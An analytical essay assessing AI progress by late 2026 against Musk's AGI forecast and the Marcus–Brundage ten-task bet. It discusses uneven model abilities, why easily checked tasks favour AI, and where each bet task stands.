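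OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with this. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, in which OpenAI judged that, compared with 2024, the model's effect was like giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable research engineer as an assistant. That would help a research company enormously, but OpenAI was describing an assistant rather than a replacement for its best scientists.

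Reading B was therefore false in December 2026, but no longer far-fetched for the end of 2027. In November, the AI Futures Project estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance of something similar.

### How one model can be both brilliant and mediocre

An AI's success at one hard task is often a poor guide to how well it does other work. A person who can do research mathematics can usually also write a competent report, so employers can learn quite a lot from a hard exam. Opus 5.5, however, beat the best of 24 experts at choosing experiments but lost to ordinary freelancers about four times out of five.

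Part of the explanation is how easily a computer can check the work. Companies train their models on problems with checkable answers, and a checker also helps after training. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. Now suppose a checker catches every mistake and the same model gets one more try at each step. The chance of failing a step drops to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance of finishing without a mistake rises to 0.9999^50, or 99.5 percent.

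An argument of 17 million lines can stay correct because Lean checks proofs very well. When the task is to design a nicer logo, the client is a poor checker, because the model may get no useful feedback until it has handed in the work.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided that they are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90 percent chance of success, the forecast is only for tasks that would take a person hours or days. The same model could therefore complete some projects that would take a person years and still be too unreliable to trust with a week of work.

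Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything else, but both expect AI to be good at tasks whose results can be checked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but suspected that it would do best where answers can be verified and would have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus sees this as a limit, while Yudkowsky worries because AI research is one of the things that can be tested.

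Apart from the question of checking, models also misunderstand what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wants. He calls this high intelligence with low wisdom, and says most of the feedback on the model has been negative. Checking proofs with a proof assistant would not reveal this defect, because a theorem's statement specifies exactly what must be proved.

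### One counterexample is enough

Reading C is false if even one person still does one task better than AI, and people still do many physical tasks better, such as LeCun's example of the dinner table. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose low opinion of humanoid robots Marcus had reported, also said that their productivity was rising by less than 0.1 a year. If he meant a tenth of a person's productivity, the robots would need about ten more years to catch up, even at a full 0.1 a year.

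Reading C still fails if it excludes physical work. Epoch AI's tasks involve no physical work, and six of the newest models fell short of the standard that Epoch AI's employees meet on them.

A defender of Musk could reply that the companies have models that outsiders cannot test. OpenAI used an internal model for Navier–Stokes, and Musk did not say that the AI in his forecast had to be on sale, so the failures of released models do not prove that no AI meets reading C. Anyone who makes this argument should be willing to name an unreleased model that is better than everyone at everything and let outsiders test it.

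Under reading C, a counterexample can show that the claim is false but not how far off it is. A pocket calculator and an AI that surpassed all of humanity at every task but one would both fail.

### The ten tasks

In December 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a test that avoids this problem. Of its ten tasks, four are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

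The bet ends on the same day as Musk's Davos deadline, and it excludes physical work. AI must complete eight of the ten tasks, including at least two from the hardest group. The two men agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of AGI.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. Earlier that summer he had said it had solved at most two. The table compares the September count with the results described above.

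| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow an unfamiliar film, know when to laugh and summarise it without inventing anything | Unmet in Marcus's count |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Unmet in Marcus's count |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in The New York Times, without invented facts | Unmet in Marcus's count |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve puzzles in it | Partly met |
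| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unmet in Marcus's count |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language | Partly met |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Unmet in Marcus's count |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Unmet in Marcus's count |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
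| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

The best argument for a count above zero concerns the last task. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and had taken months to verify. The bet requires a perfect score on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so this proof doesn't formally meet it. But the 20 papers must rely only on results that are already in the computer libraries or close to them, which makes each much easier than Fermat's Last Theorem.

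ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores the day after Marcus's count, and the scores are relevant to the video-game task. Astra did what the task describes, but in small abstract games designed to need very little background knowledge. The task's wording, "almost any new video game", would also include long games with fast action, a story and many unwritten conventions.

The programming task requires an AI to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of error-free code from a plain description, possibly from a non-expert. The Riemann proof is far longer, at 17 million lines, and is free of errors in the sense that counts, but its Lean code starts from an exact statement. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra weakest when it has to work from a plain description. A success rate of 50 percent would also not meet the requirement of reliability.

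Whether AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery under the bet depends on whether the discovery was "paradigm-shifting" and made with "little or no" human help. The Riemann proof does not meet the second condition, because Alpöge chose the approach. Navier–Stokes may be a better candidate. On the first condition, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams thinks the Riemann proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either.

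None of these results shows progress on the film, the novel or the screenplay. AI might manage the legal briefs next, because a program can look up whether a case exists but has no similar way to check whether a joke is funny.

Marcus's count may also be stricter than his bet. He counted tasks that AI had solved, but the judges are to decide whether a task is feasible with around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so they can give credit for a task that nobody has attempted. By those rules I would put the December score at one probable success and two or three arguable ones, well short of eight.

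### Both sides can claim to be right

AI's abilities are so uneven that a forecast can't be scored unless it names a test. Jessicata already had this problem when grading Musk's 2024 version in *2025 in AI predictions*, and a year of progress has made it worse. Musk can now point to the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had proved in 167 years, and Marcus can point to an obituary with a made-up fact, without either needing to dispute the other's evidence.

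In September, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made claims about GPT-6 Astra being AGI. Marcus challenged them on the day the ARC scores came out, replying that success on a test with AGI in its name is not proof of AGI. ARC Prize would presumably agree, since it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says its tests measure the gap that remains.

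Yudkowsky has a stronger claim than Musk to have named a test beforehand. He says that for three decades people singled out the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other mathematical result, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It would be a little too convenient to decide after the proof that it was never a good test. Few people expected a proof so soon. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

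Still, choosing a test in advance doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing. Williams takes Yudkowsky's warning seriously but considers the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle with ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding. The results on freelance projects and at Epoch AI are consistent with this so far, but Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the freelance projects, so the gap may be closing.

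Unlike the Davos forecast, the bet between Marcus and Brundage has a list of tasks, a cost limit, a date and judges whom both sides accept. It still leaves room for argument, because the judges have broad discretion and someone must decide what counts as Oscar-calibre. Musk has had two chances to agree to terms of his own. According to Marcus, he did not respond to either million-dollar offer, the second of which concerned the August 2026 version of his forecast.
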